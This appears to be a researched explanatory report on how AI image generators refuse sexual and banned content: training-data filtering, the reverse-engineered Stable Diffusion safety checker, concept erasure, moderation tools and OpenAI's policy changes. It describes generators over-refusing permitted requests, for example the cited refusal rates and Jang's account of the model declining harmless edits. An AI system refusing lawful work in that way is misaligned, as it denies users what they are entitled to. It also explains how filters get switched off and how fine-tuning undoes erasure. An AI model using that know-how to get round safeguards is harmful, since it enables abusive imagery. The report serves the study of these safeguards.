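# Sexual content and banned objects in AI image generators: what is refused, how it is blocked, and whether blocking reduces harm

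## What image generators are meant to refuse, and where a request can be blocked

An AI image generator makes or edits pictures from a written request (the prompt), an uploaded picture, or both. The companies that offer generators forbid sexual images of children, sexual images of real people who have not agreed to them, most other explicit material, and certain pictures of weapons, drugs and other objects. They enforce these rules with technical blocks, and app stores, payment firms and governments add their own blocks outside the generator. People disagree about how much harm these measures prevent, since someone blocked by one tool can often find another.

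Where a request can be blocked depends partly on who runs the model. A hosted generator runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can check every prompt and every picture. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) and then run and alter the model on their own computer, where no provider checks the prompts or pictures.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

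Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models that first appeared in 2022, uses a common design. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes the design's three parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. A denoising network starts from random noise and, guided by those numbers, removes the noise until a compressed picture remains. An autoencoder then expands this picture to full size. The starting noise differs each time, so the same prompt gives a different picture on every run, and the wording alone doesn't determine whether the result will break a rule.

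To train the network, developers take captioned images, often billions of them from the web, add noise to each, and adjust the weights until the network can predict what noise to remove. The web contains a great deal of pornography, and so do the training datasets. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites audits that found pornography, images of people who had not consented, or known child abuse material in general-purpose datasets such as LAION-5B and ImageNet. The training images affect what a network can produce. An "undressing" app from 2019 could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women.

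Removing forbidden images from the training data is still not enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. Creţu and colleagues point out that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may likewise combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse images. A developer who wants to rule this out through the training data has to remove one of the two categories, and both are large.

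### Five kinds of forbidden picture

Company policies tend to group pictures by what they show. Grouping them by harm makes it easier to see what a block is for.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children, including synthetic imagery where the law covers it. Creţu and colleagues list claims that synthetic CSAM damages the reputation and mental health of the children it depicts and revictimises survivors whose images are reworked. It may also hinder police investigating real cases and dull people's sense that the abuse is wrong. These last two harms can occur even if the child depicted does not exist, which is the main argument for treating the making itself as the offence. Laws around the world already criminalise photographic synthetic material that reproduces a real child's likeness. The law on drawings and wholly invented children varies by country.

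Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is a real or synthetic intimate picture of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. The victims are mostly women and girls. Ding and colleagues describe psychological, financial and reputational damage, and a wider effect of women withdrawing from online life. Some schools in Australia and South Korea now let pupils remove their photographs from the yearbook. Ding and colleagues count making the images, sharing them and threatening to do either as abuse, so a picture can be abusive even if its maker shows it to nobody. The public seems to agree. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexualised images on X, cites survey research that found strong opposition to both creating and sharing such images. Legislators have been slower to cover creation. The US federal statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, prohibits distribution,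 while a Texas law of the same year also makes creation an offence. Laws also differ on what counts as an intimate image.

Explicit pictures of fictional or consenting adults do not show a victim. People object to them because children come across them and because photographs of people went into the training data without their agreement. Many countries allow adults to make and view such material, so the ban is mostly company policy, which companies can reverse. Some have begun to add "spicy" or erotic modes. A picture of a naked adult does not show whether the person exists or agreed to it, so a provider that wants to allow this category but forbid non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) needs information from outside the image.

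Companies also restrict pictures of lawful objects, such as guns, knives, cannabis, cigarettes and alcohol, because of who may see them or because advertisers or local rules require it. A picture of a rifle doesn't injure anyone, and the law seldom forbids it.

Pictures that instruct, advertise or forge differ from pictures that only show the same objects, because someone can use them to harm a third party. Examples include a diagram for building a weapon, an advertisement for illegal drugs and a fake identity card. The law usually applies to the use or the intent, as in fraud or illegal sale, while company policy also restricts the picture itself. Harmful and harmless requests can be similar. In *OVERT*, a set of test prompts, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) classed a request to show someone forging a signature on a cheque as harmful, but similar acts inside a video game as harmless.

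### No single list

There is no agreed list of what image generators should refuse. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of image classifiers, took its 11 categories from the content policy of DALL·E, OpenAI's early image generator: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. Other researchers had used the same list. OpenAI rewrote the policy in January 2024, so the benchmark tests classifiers against an older version. The three people who labelled the images had written definitions but still agreed only moderately, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

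Other developers have their own lists. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) count 14 categories in Meta's Llama Guard, six in Google's ShieldGemma and 314 in AIR-BENCH, a compilation of real-world policies. They then labelled one set of images under five increasingly strict policies, and the share labelled "unsafe" ranged from 0% to 59%. That range doesn't estimate how much real companies differ, because Google's Gemini generated the five policies and the two extremes are deliberately odd (the strictest forbids a kiss), according to the paper's supplement. It does show that whether an image is "unsafe" depends on the policy applied to it.

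Recent work therefore trains classifiers to apply whatever policy they are given. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), three AI models record what is in an image, such as a real firearm, a cannabis leaf or a medical setting, and a written rule then determines whether the image is labelled "block" or "pass". One social-media rule in the paper's set allows displays of real weapons, while a school rule blocks them, along with toy guns and magic wands. Of the 265 test images, 262 appear with both labels under different rules.

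Existing classifiers are poor at applying different policies to the same image. On a score that gives credit only when a classifier judges an image correctly under both a permissive and a strict policy, Llama Guard 4 reached 1.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 18.8, GPT-5.4 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash 50.6. The classifier that Song and colleagues trained for this task reached 72.1. Newer general models have appeared since, but the low scores suggest that many filters react to a gun or a nipple regardless of the policy in force. The ban on sexualising minors hardly varies between policies. Six of the seven nudity policies in the collection block any such content without exception, and the seventh, for medical reference, exempts only medical and educational material.

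### Where a block can sit

A forbidden image can be blocked at many points in its production and distribution. For non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) alone, Ding and colleagues identify 11 kinds of technology involved, from datasets and models through search engines and advertising platforms to cloud hosts and payment processors. Most of the blocks that companies and lawmakers have tried fall at eight points.

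| Point | What the block does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer removes images before training | The model can combine what remains |
| Weights | The developer alters the trained model so that it no longer draws a given thing (concept erasure), or trains it to decline | Further training can undo the change if the weights are public |
| Input filter | The provider checks the prompt and any uploaded picture before an image exists | Innocent words can yield a forbidden picture, and alarming words a harmless one |
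| Output filter | The provider checks the finished image before the user sees it | Consent and exact age are not visible |
| Account | The provider verifies, limits or suspends a user | The user may go to another provider |
| Model hub | A site for sharing models removes some of them | Copies may survive elsewhere |
| App store or payment firm | The firm removes an app or stops handling its money | Websites and other ways to pay remain |
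| Law | The state punishes making, sharing or supplying, or orders removal | Enforcement is slow and stops at borders |

The developer is responsible for the blocks in the first two rows, and for an open-weight model they are the only technical blocks included in the download. But fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on a chosen set of pictures, can restore what the developer removed. Creţu and colleagues tested the removal of children from training data, using a harmless stand-in for abuse material, and concluded that current methods give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. The removal also made the models worse at drawing things such as playgrounds.

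The layers in a hosted generator overlap, and a user who gets no picture may not know which layer was responsible. Google Cloud explains to its business customers a distinction that users rarely see. Either the model itself declines, usually with a sentence of explanation, or a separate filter blocks the prompt or the finished image and returns a code. The checks around the model can matter more than the model itself. When Cheng and colleagues sent DALL·E 3 harmless prompts that touched on individual privacy, the system refused 7.5% of them through the API and 88% through the ChatGPT website.

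Most laws on intimate deepfakes apply only after an image has been made. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws across 44 US states and found that only five explicitly target technology companies, while the great majority punish individuals. The federal act requires platforms to take down a reported image within 48 hours, but by then someone has already seen it. A Minnesota law passed in May 2026 applies earlier, forbidding services from letting users "nudify" a picture.

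### Prevented or moved

Defenders of blocking argue that a large share of the people who make fake nudes may be casual users who would give up at the first refusal, since making one used to take skill and patience but now takes only an upload and a few minutes. Events at X around the turn of 2026 support this. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), by Ding and Suresh, had already counted nearly 200 "nudifying" programs built on face-swapping models available since 2017, so determined users had plenty of tools. Yet when Grok, the chatbot on X, began to generate undressed images of people on request, it produced more than 6,700 of them an hour. Some of those users surely came from other tools, but it is hard to believe that most did.

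Critics respond that blocking leads to displacement, meaning that a blocked user gets the same result from another tool or site. The best measurement so far covers sites that share deepfakes and provides no direct data on generators. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined two events that occurred a week apart in spring 2025, the House of Representatives' passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the shutdown of MrDeepfakes, one of the largest such sites. They followed three other sites for 23 weeks. To estimate what would have happened without these events, they compared each deepfake section with a mix of the same site's other pornographic sections, weighted to match its earlier activity. Relative to that baseline, one site gained about 737 deepfake posts a week, a second gained about 103 in its AI-generated category,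 and a request board on the third gained about 3,294.

That is strong evidence against a general retreat, but weaker evidence that users migrated. On the first site, the rise began in March, before either event. On the second, posts tagged "fakes" showed no significant change, and users may have switched labels. AI tools were also improving quickly in those months, which would increase activity in the deepfake sections but not in the comparison sections. Because nobody tracked the users of the closed site, the study doesn't show what share of them moved. The wider research on banning online communities, which Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro review, is mixed. Some bans reduced activity on the platform that imposed them, and others sent people to less visible places.

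The second complaint is over-refusal, the blocking of requests that the provider's own policy allows. Cheng and colleagues ran harmless and harmful prompts through five systems and found that those that stopped more of the harmful prompts also refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. Those systems are now old. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 for 0.3%. The refused prompts included neutral ones, such as a request about the social environment for women in Bangladesh. The test's prompts about race and religion are not typical requests, and it did not measure which system lets more harmful requests through. Still, such a wide gap on the same prompts makes it doubtful that safety requires heavy over-refusal.

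A short formula puts the effect of the block and of displacement on one scale:

harm averted = attempts × share blocked × (1 − share displaced)

The displaced share is the fraction of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere. In an invented example, people make 1,000 attempts to get a forbidden picture from a hosted generator, and the provider blocks 980 of them (98%). If 30% of those 980 succeed with another tool, 294 are displaced and 686 are averted. Improving the filter to 99% would raise the number averted by only seven, to 693. Cutting displacement to 20% with the original filter would raise it by 98, to 784. Once a filter is good, most of the remaining gain depends on what happens outside the company that runs it, but almost nobody has measured the displaced share.

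In the formula, an "attempt" should mean one person's effort to obtain one image, however many prompts it takes. If each prompt has an independent 2% chance of getting past the block, someone who sends 35 prompts has about an even chance of getting at least one picture, so a block rate per prompt overstates how well blocking works. Leaving out people who never try because they expect a refusal understates its effect.

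The formula also leaves out lawful users. Suppose, again hypothetically, that the same generator receives 100,000 permitted requests and wrongly refuses 1% of them. That is 1,000 wrongful refusals, slightly more than the 980 attempts it rightly stopped. Few people would hesitate to accept that tradeoff to block abuse images of children, but it would be hard to defend for pictures of rifles, where the harm in each attempt may be close to zero.

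## Stable Diffusion: a filter users could remove, and attempts to build a model without the content

Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion in August 2022, at first for researchers only, and released it to the public twelve days later. Companies with comparable generators, such as OpenAI with DALL·E, had not released their models' weights, partly because they thought it too risky. As a precaution, Stability AI included a safety checker in the same download as the weights, an output filter that blacked out explicit images. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) found that the developers had added the filter only three days before the public release.

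### How the safety checker works

The developers published the filter's code but did not explain what it blocked, so Rando and colleagues worked that out from the code:

1. The model makes a picture from the prompt.
2. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, turns the picture into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. CLIP can also turn words into vectors, and a word's vector lies close to those of pictures that show the thing.
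3. The filter compares the picture's vector with 17 fixed vectors, each standing for one forbidden concept.
4. If the picture is too similar to any of the 17, the filter withholds it.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a picture's vector v and a concept's vector c,

cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

Here v · c is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖v‖ and ‖c‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold, and the filter withholds the picture if any score exceeds its threshold. The thresholds look low, between 0.18 and 0.22, because in CLIP even a picture and its own caption rarely score near 1.

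Three further vectors represent "special care" concepts. If a picture is close to one of them, the filter lowers the thresholds for all 17 forbidden concepts by 0.01. For example, a picture that scores 0.185 against a concept with a threshold of 0.19 would normally pass, but the filter withholds it if it also resembles a special care concept.

The developers had published the filter's concepts only as numbers. Rando and colleagues ran a long list of words through CLIP, looked for matching vectors, and recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. They later learned of a list in a little-known online repository, which confirmed the result. All 17 concepts concern sex or nudity, and the three special care concepts all describe children. No concept covers violence or gore, and violent test pictures, including some of children, passed the filter. The filter also allowed realistic pictures of real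 people in invented scenes, which OpenAI prohibited in DALL·E at the time.

Even within its narrow subject, the filter missed some sexual pictures and blocked some harmless ones. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 pictures. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". For some reason CLIP places pictures of Trump near the concept "nsfw", and the filter inherits such accidental associations because it uses CLIP to measure similarity. The developers said they had hidden the filter's concepts to spare users from reading explicit words. Rando and colleagues thought this was a fair reason, but that hiding the concepts did more harm than good because businesses that built on the model could not tell that the filter ignored violence.

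A more basic weakness is that the checker is a separate program that runs after the model has finished, whatever concepts it looks for. The model makes the same pictures with or without it. A website that hosts Stable Diffusion can run the filter whether or not its customers want it, but someone running the model on a home computer can turn it off. The filter still spares people explicit pictures they did not ask for, and it gives app developers who keep the default settings a basic safeguard without extra work. But anyone set on making forbidden pictures has a reason to turn it off.

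Rando and colleagues concluded that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would probably prevent far more misuse than any output filter. Stability AI tried this a few months after the first release.

### Removing explicit pictures before training

For version 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data and trained a new model on the rest. The training took 150,000 graphics-processor hours, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). Users complained that the pictures had got worse. The filtering had removed other subjects besides nudity, and retraining took too much computing for anyone to do it repeatedly to find out which change was to blame. Version 2.1 filtered less strictly. Many users who disliked the filtered versions kept using an older one, which they could do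 because Stability AI could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

The filtering roughly halved the number of pictures with nudity in one test. Gandikota and colleagues gave versions 1.4 and 2.0 the same 4,703 prompts, from a public collection designed to draw out inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Either the filter missed a lot of nudity, or the model could still learn to produce it from the images that remained.

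A year later, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that Stable Diffusion's training data had contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The model's developers had drawn on LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned web images, compiled by the German non-profit LAION. Thiel searched part of it by comparing digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, then used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates. No one on the team had to look at the material. Stanford Internet Observatory, where Thiel worked, says in its summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, that the researchers reported matches to the US clearing house for such reports and that a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed them where possible.

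The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that Thiel's team had examined about 32 million entries, under 1% of the dataset, and called the number of validated images "a significant undercount".

It is unclear how much these images affected what the models could draw. They were a few thousand among billions, and a model that can combine concepts can produce such material without them. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* quotes a passage from Thiel's report saying that the images do not necessarily have a drastic influence beyond that ability to combine concepts, but probably have some. Thiel was more concerned about repeated copies of the same image, because repetition makes a model better able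 to reproduce a particular victim's likeness. There is reason to remove the images whatever their effect on the models, because each one records a crime against a real child and is illegal to possess.

LAION took down LAION-5B and a smaller dataset within days. In August 2024 it announced that it had deleted more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse imagery and put a cleaned dataset back online, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The cleaning protects developers who download the list from now on, but it doesn't change copies that others had already made or models that had already been trained, including the widely used Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stanford Internet Observatory recommended checking new datasets against lists of known abuse images before training.

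### What filtering can achieve: seven training sets

Version 2.0 differed from its predecessors in several ways, so comparing them cannot show what filtering does by itself. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this by training the same model from scratch on seven sets of images, keeping everything else the same, including the settings and the number of training steps. The model has 1.2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

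The 7.94 million images came from other image generators. A classifier called LlavaGuard checked each one against nine categories, from hate to disasters, and labelled about 96,000 (1.2%) unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues removed all the unsafe images from one training set, and for two others they added copies of them until they made up 5% and 9.6% of the set. They used three smaller sets to test the effect of the share of unsafe images separately from the effect of their number. Each trained model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to produce unsafe content, and LlavaGuard classified them.

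| Training images | Share unsafe | Number unsafe | Unsafe pictures, all prompts | Unsafe pictures, harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 18.3% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 22.8% |
| 8.24 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 23.8% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 29.0% |
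| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 26.0% |

Models trained on more unsafe images produced more unsafe pictures, but the effect quickly diminished. Raising the share of unsafe images in the training data from zero to 1.2% increased the unsafe output rate by four percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. A developer who removes half of the unsafe images from a badly contaminated dataset may therefore see almost no improvement. On harmless prompts, about 1% of every model's outputs were unsafe, so ordinary users would not notice the difference.

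The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. Two training sets contained the same 96,000 unsafe images, one among 7.94 million images and the other among a million. The model trained on the smaller set produced more unsafe images (26.2% against 20.6%). When the share stayed at 1.2%, cutting the dataset from 7.94 million to a million images made no statistically significant difference. The model trained on only 100,000 images did worse, possibly because such a small dataset weakens a model in general.

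The results differed greatly between categories. In the next table, the second column gives each category's share of the 96,000 unsafe training images. The other columns give the percentage of all 10,000 generated pictures that LlavaGuard placed in the category, for the four large training sets. Only a tenth of the prompts were aimed at any one category, so 5% is high.

| Category | Part of unsafe training images | 0% unsafe | 1.2% unsafe | 5% unsafe | 9.6% unsafe |
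|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98 | 5.47 | 6.42 | 7.11 |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39 | 3.20 | 3.70 | 3.88 |
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71 | 4.54 | 5.06 | 5.07 |
| Criminal planning | 0.7% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.92 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Animal cruelty | 1.6% | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 1.99 |
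| Disasters | 0.8% | 1.40 | 1.31 | 2.28 | 2.29 |

Nudity rose by two thirds between the fully filtered set and the original one, then levelled off. Weapons and drugs were the largest group of unsafe training images but rose by only 0.8 points, perhaps because many pictures of guns remained among the images LlavaGuard classified as safe. Hate and self-harm showed no reliable trend across the seven training sets. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model must be trained on nudity to generate it well, whereas whether a scene is hateful depends on how ordinary things are combined. The comparison between 0% and 1.2% is the least confounded, because the repeated copies in the two most contaminated sets also changed the mix of categories.

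The model that had seen no image labelled unsafe still had an unsafe rate of 16.6%. LlavaGuard might have missed some unsafe images, so Friedrich and colleagues trained another model only on images that four different classifiers all labelled safe, which meant discarding a further 14.7% of the filtered set. The unsafe rate fell only to 13.6%. The artificial training images did not appear to be the cause, because a model trained on 1.5 million filtered web photographs did worse, at 23.1%. Friedrich and colleagues concluded that most of the remaining unsafe images come from the model's ability to combine harmless things into a harmful picture.

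That is probably mostly right, but some of the 16.6% may be measurement error. A quarter of the way through training, the fully filtered model had an unsafe rate of roughly 30%, about twice its final rate, although it had been trained on no more unsafe images by then than by the end. Partly trained models produce poor images, and LlavaGuard may mistake a mangled body for an injured one. In a later test, Friedrich and colleagues saw the classifier flag distorted images as unsafe.

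Changing the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, also helped. The fully filtered model had an unsafe rate of 14.7% with an ordinary CLIP encoder and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version that other researchers had retrained to suppress unsafe meanings.

The filtered and unfiltered models scored about the same on resemblance to real photographs, match to the prompt and predicted human preference. This doesn't settle the complaints about Stable Diffusion 2.0, because Friedrich and colleagues removed only 1.2% of the images, while Stability AI had filtered out other subjects too. Their quality tests also used captions of everyday scenes, which would reveal little about damage to figure drawing, for example.

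Fine-tuning on safe images reduced the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers considered safe, as a developer might do to improve a model's style. The unsafe rate of the fully filtered model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The rates of the other large models rose by less, but filtering still gave some advantage. The most likely reason for the increases is that the fine-tuned models produce more realistic images, so the classifiers recognise more of what the images show.

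All of these percentages depend on the classifier. Friedrich and colleagues used four, and the unsafe rate for the fully filtered model was 16.6% with LlavaGuard, 9.2% with Meta's LlamaGuard-3, 19.3% with Google's ShieldGemma 2 and 9.2% with the old Stable Diffusion safety checker. The results differed even more for the original training images, of which LlavaGuard labelled 1.2% unsafe and LlamaGuard-3 labelled 12.8%, so a training set with "0% unsafe" images meets only one classifier's standard. By all four measures, the fully filtered model was the safest of the large ones and the unsafe rate rose with contamination. The rates also vary by chance. When Friedrich and colleagues repeated the training and image generation with different random starting points, individual results for the fully filtered model ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, with an average of 17.7%, compared with 21.8% for the model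 with 1.2% contamination.

The experiment covers one type of model and provides no direct evidence about illegal material, because Friedrich and colleagues did not, and legally could not, train or test on CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Friedrich also works at Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image models and provided computing for the study, although the finding that filtering falls short does not favor developers.

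They also ran their prompts through 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year. The share with nudity stayed flat while the shares with hate and self-harm rose, which is consistent with developers filtering out explicit pictures and paying less attention to the rest. Newer models also draw more realistically and follow prompts more closely, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that developers have become careless.

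### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Retraining a large model every time someone finds a problem is too expensive, so concept erasure edits the finished model's weights instead. A method that Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023 needs only the name of the concept, such as "nudity", and no pictures.

The method changes the noise that the model predicts, using two copies of the model. One copy stays frozen, and training pushes the other towards this target (with the notation slightly simplified):

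ε_new(x, c, t) = ε_old(x, t) − η [ε_old(x, c, t) − ε_old(x, t)]

- x is the half-finished picture, and t is the step that the process has reached.
- c is the text that names the unwanted concept.
- ε_old(x, t) is the noise that the frozen copy predicts when it has no prompt.
- ε_old(x, c, t) is the noise that the frozen copy predicts when c is the prompt.
- ε_new(x, c, t) is the noise that the edited copy should learn to predict when c is the prompt.
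- η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure.

The expression in square brackets is how much the word changes the prediction. Normal image generation adds a multiple of this difference, which steers the picture towards the prompt. Erasure subtracts a multiple instead, so the word steers the picture away from what it names. Suppose the frozen copy's prediction for one point in the picture is 0.50 without a prompt and 0.62 with "nudity", a difference of 0.12. The edited copy then learns to predict 0.38 if η = 1, or 0.14 if η = 3.

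Training takes only 1,000 small updates. Changing the parts of the network that respond directly to the prompt is enough to erase an artist's style. Erasing nudity requires changing the other parts, because a model may draw it even when the prompt doesn't mention it. On the same 4,703 prompts as before, Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity erased produced 134 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from the original and 417 from the expensively retrained version 2.0.

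Erasing nudity from a model also degrades its harmless pictures. Gandikota and colleagues tested three strengths of erasure (η) and measured how often a classifier could still recognise ordinary objects, such as a church or a golf ball, in the model's pictures. The method removed 83% of the nudity at η = 1, 88% at η = 3 and 92% at η = 10, while recognition of objects fell by 7%, 14% and 34% respectively. Raising η from 3 to 10 therefore removed only 4 more percentage points of nudity but increased the loss of recognition by 20 points.

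Erasing a concept does the most damage to a model's pictures of closely related things. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) points out that erasing "nudity" makes pictures of a "woman" or a "person" worse. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of damage with 5,056 prompts about everyday objects in various sizes, colours and materials. Before any erasure, Stable Diffusion drew what the prompt asked for about 92% of the time. Afterwards, it drew the objects it was supposed to keep only 53% to 68% of the time, depending on which of six erasure methods was used. Results were worst for the objects closest in meaning to the erased one. Erasing "red car", for instance, damaged "red bus". The models still drew the erased object in 23% to 35% of cases.

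Newer methods reportedly strike a better balance between erasing a concept and following prompts. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that its method, CeFlune, raised the average erasure score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 14% to 97%, while the score for how well pictures match their prompts fell only from 25.75 to 24.57. A competing method scored 100% on erasure, but its match score fell to 14.07. However, an average over general prompts can hide damage to a few closely related subjects, a problem Saha and colleagues had criticised in earlier evaluations.

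It is also unclear whether erasure removes a concept from the model. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between making a picture of the concept less likely and disrupting the process that leads from the prompt to the picture. The second may leave the model's knowledge of the concept in place. They also found a tension between limiting side effects and withstanding hostile prompts. Gandikota and colleagues had hoped that erasure would make weights safe to release, because users cannot switch it off like a filter. But *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) shows that further training can bring erased concepts back.

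### What open models produced in 2026

Four years after the first safety checker, open-weight models still often produced the sexual content it was meant to stop, and even more often produced violence, which it didn't screen for. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested five of these models. Three were standard releases: Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. The other two were community versions that users had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL and advertised as able to make explicit pictures. All five were tested with external filters switched off, so the results reflect only the blocks inside the weights.

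They had a language model rewrite news captions as harmful prompts in five categories. Eight people then rated 1,500 pictures, including 250 made from the original captions for comparison. The table shows how often the raters found the intended kind of harm, even in a mild form.

| Kind of prompt | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev | Community version of 1.5 | Community version of SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
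| Sexual | 32% | 36% | 66% | 54% | 50% |
| Gore | 74% | 98% | 94% | 84% | 96% |
| Stereotypes | 34% | 66% | 36% | 46% | 40% |
| Self-harm | 22% | 58% | 60% | 4% | 28% |
| Hate | 28% | 70% | 62% | 32% | 36% |

Each percentage is based on only 50 pictures, so it could easily be off by ten points or more. All the raters were Greek, and they agreed less about hate and stereotypes than about sex and violence. Still, the gap between gore and sexual content is far too large to be due to chance. It fits the history of developers concentrating on nudity and leaving violence alone.

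In this table, a standard model, FLUX.1-dev, has the highest rate for sexual content, and the community versions do not stand out. But when OpenAI's moderation tool checked the full set of pictures, it flagged 46% and 33% of the two community models' pictures from sexual prompts and only 10% to 11% of the standard models'. The two results may be compatible, because the raters counted mild cases too, while the tool flagged less than a third of the pictures they considered sexual, presumably the most explicit ones. If so, standard models often produce nudity or suggestive pictures, and the community versions' pictures tend to be more explicit. The fairest comparison is between SDXL and the version that users made from it. The share of flagged pictures tripled from 10.6% to 32.6%, which suggests that fine-tuning undid much of whatever restraint the original weights had.

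A website that cannot control which model its users run can still check the pictures they upload. Giakoumoglou and colleagues therefore compared the results of three moderation tools with the human ratings. The table gives the share of harmful pictures that each tool caught at a standard setting.

| Kind of harm | OpenAI's moderation tool | Amazon Rekognition | Google's ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
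| Sexual | 30% | 71% | 20% |
| Violence | 69% | 63% | 37% |
| Stereotypes | 8% | 0% | 32% |
| Self-harm | 15% | 65% | 59% |
| Hate | 4% | 7% | 56% |

The tools that caught more harmful pictures often raised more false alarms too. When OpenAI's tool flagged a picture as sexual, it was right 98% of the time, while Rekognition was right 65% of the time. ShieldGemma caught a high share of self-harm pictures but raised false alarms in nine out of ten cases.

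A website using OpenAI's tool could catch many more sexual pictures by lowering the threshold, though it would also get more false alarms. The tool scores a sexual picture higher than a harmless one about 92% of the time. Changing the threshold would not help with stereotypes, where all three tools ranked pictures no better than chance. Two of the tools have no category for stereotypes or hate, so, like the 2022 safety checker, they can't detect content they weren't designed to find.

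## OpenAI: layered checks from DALL·E 2 to ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI does not release the weights of its image generators, so users cannot switch off its checks as they could with Stable Diffusion. The choice of what to refuse therefore matters more, because the rules apply to every user, including people whose requests are lawful.

### How the rules changed

DALL·E 2's 2022 content policy banned 11 categories of subject matter, including politics and health as well as sex and violence. OpenAI also prohibited realistic pictures of real people in invented scenes. The *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI's 2023 account of that model's risks and safeguards, still lists medical nudity as an example of harmful output that early versions produced in violation of the content policy. To keep public figures out of pictures, OpenAI combined refusals by ChatGPT, a blocklist of names and a classifier that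 removed finished pictures that showed them.

The approach changed in March 2025, when OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, wrote that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm. Without clear guidelines, she wrote, the model had refused to make a person in a picture look heavier or more Asian, which implied that being either was somehow offensive. She argued that staff at AI companies should not decide what other people may create. She also thought companies give too much weight to imagined worst cases, because nobody sees the jokes, lessons and artworks that a refusal prevents.

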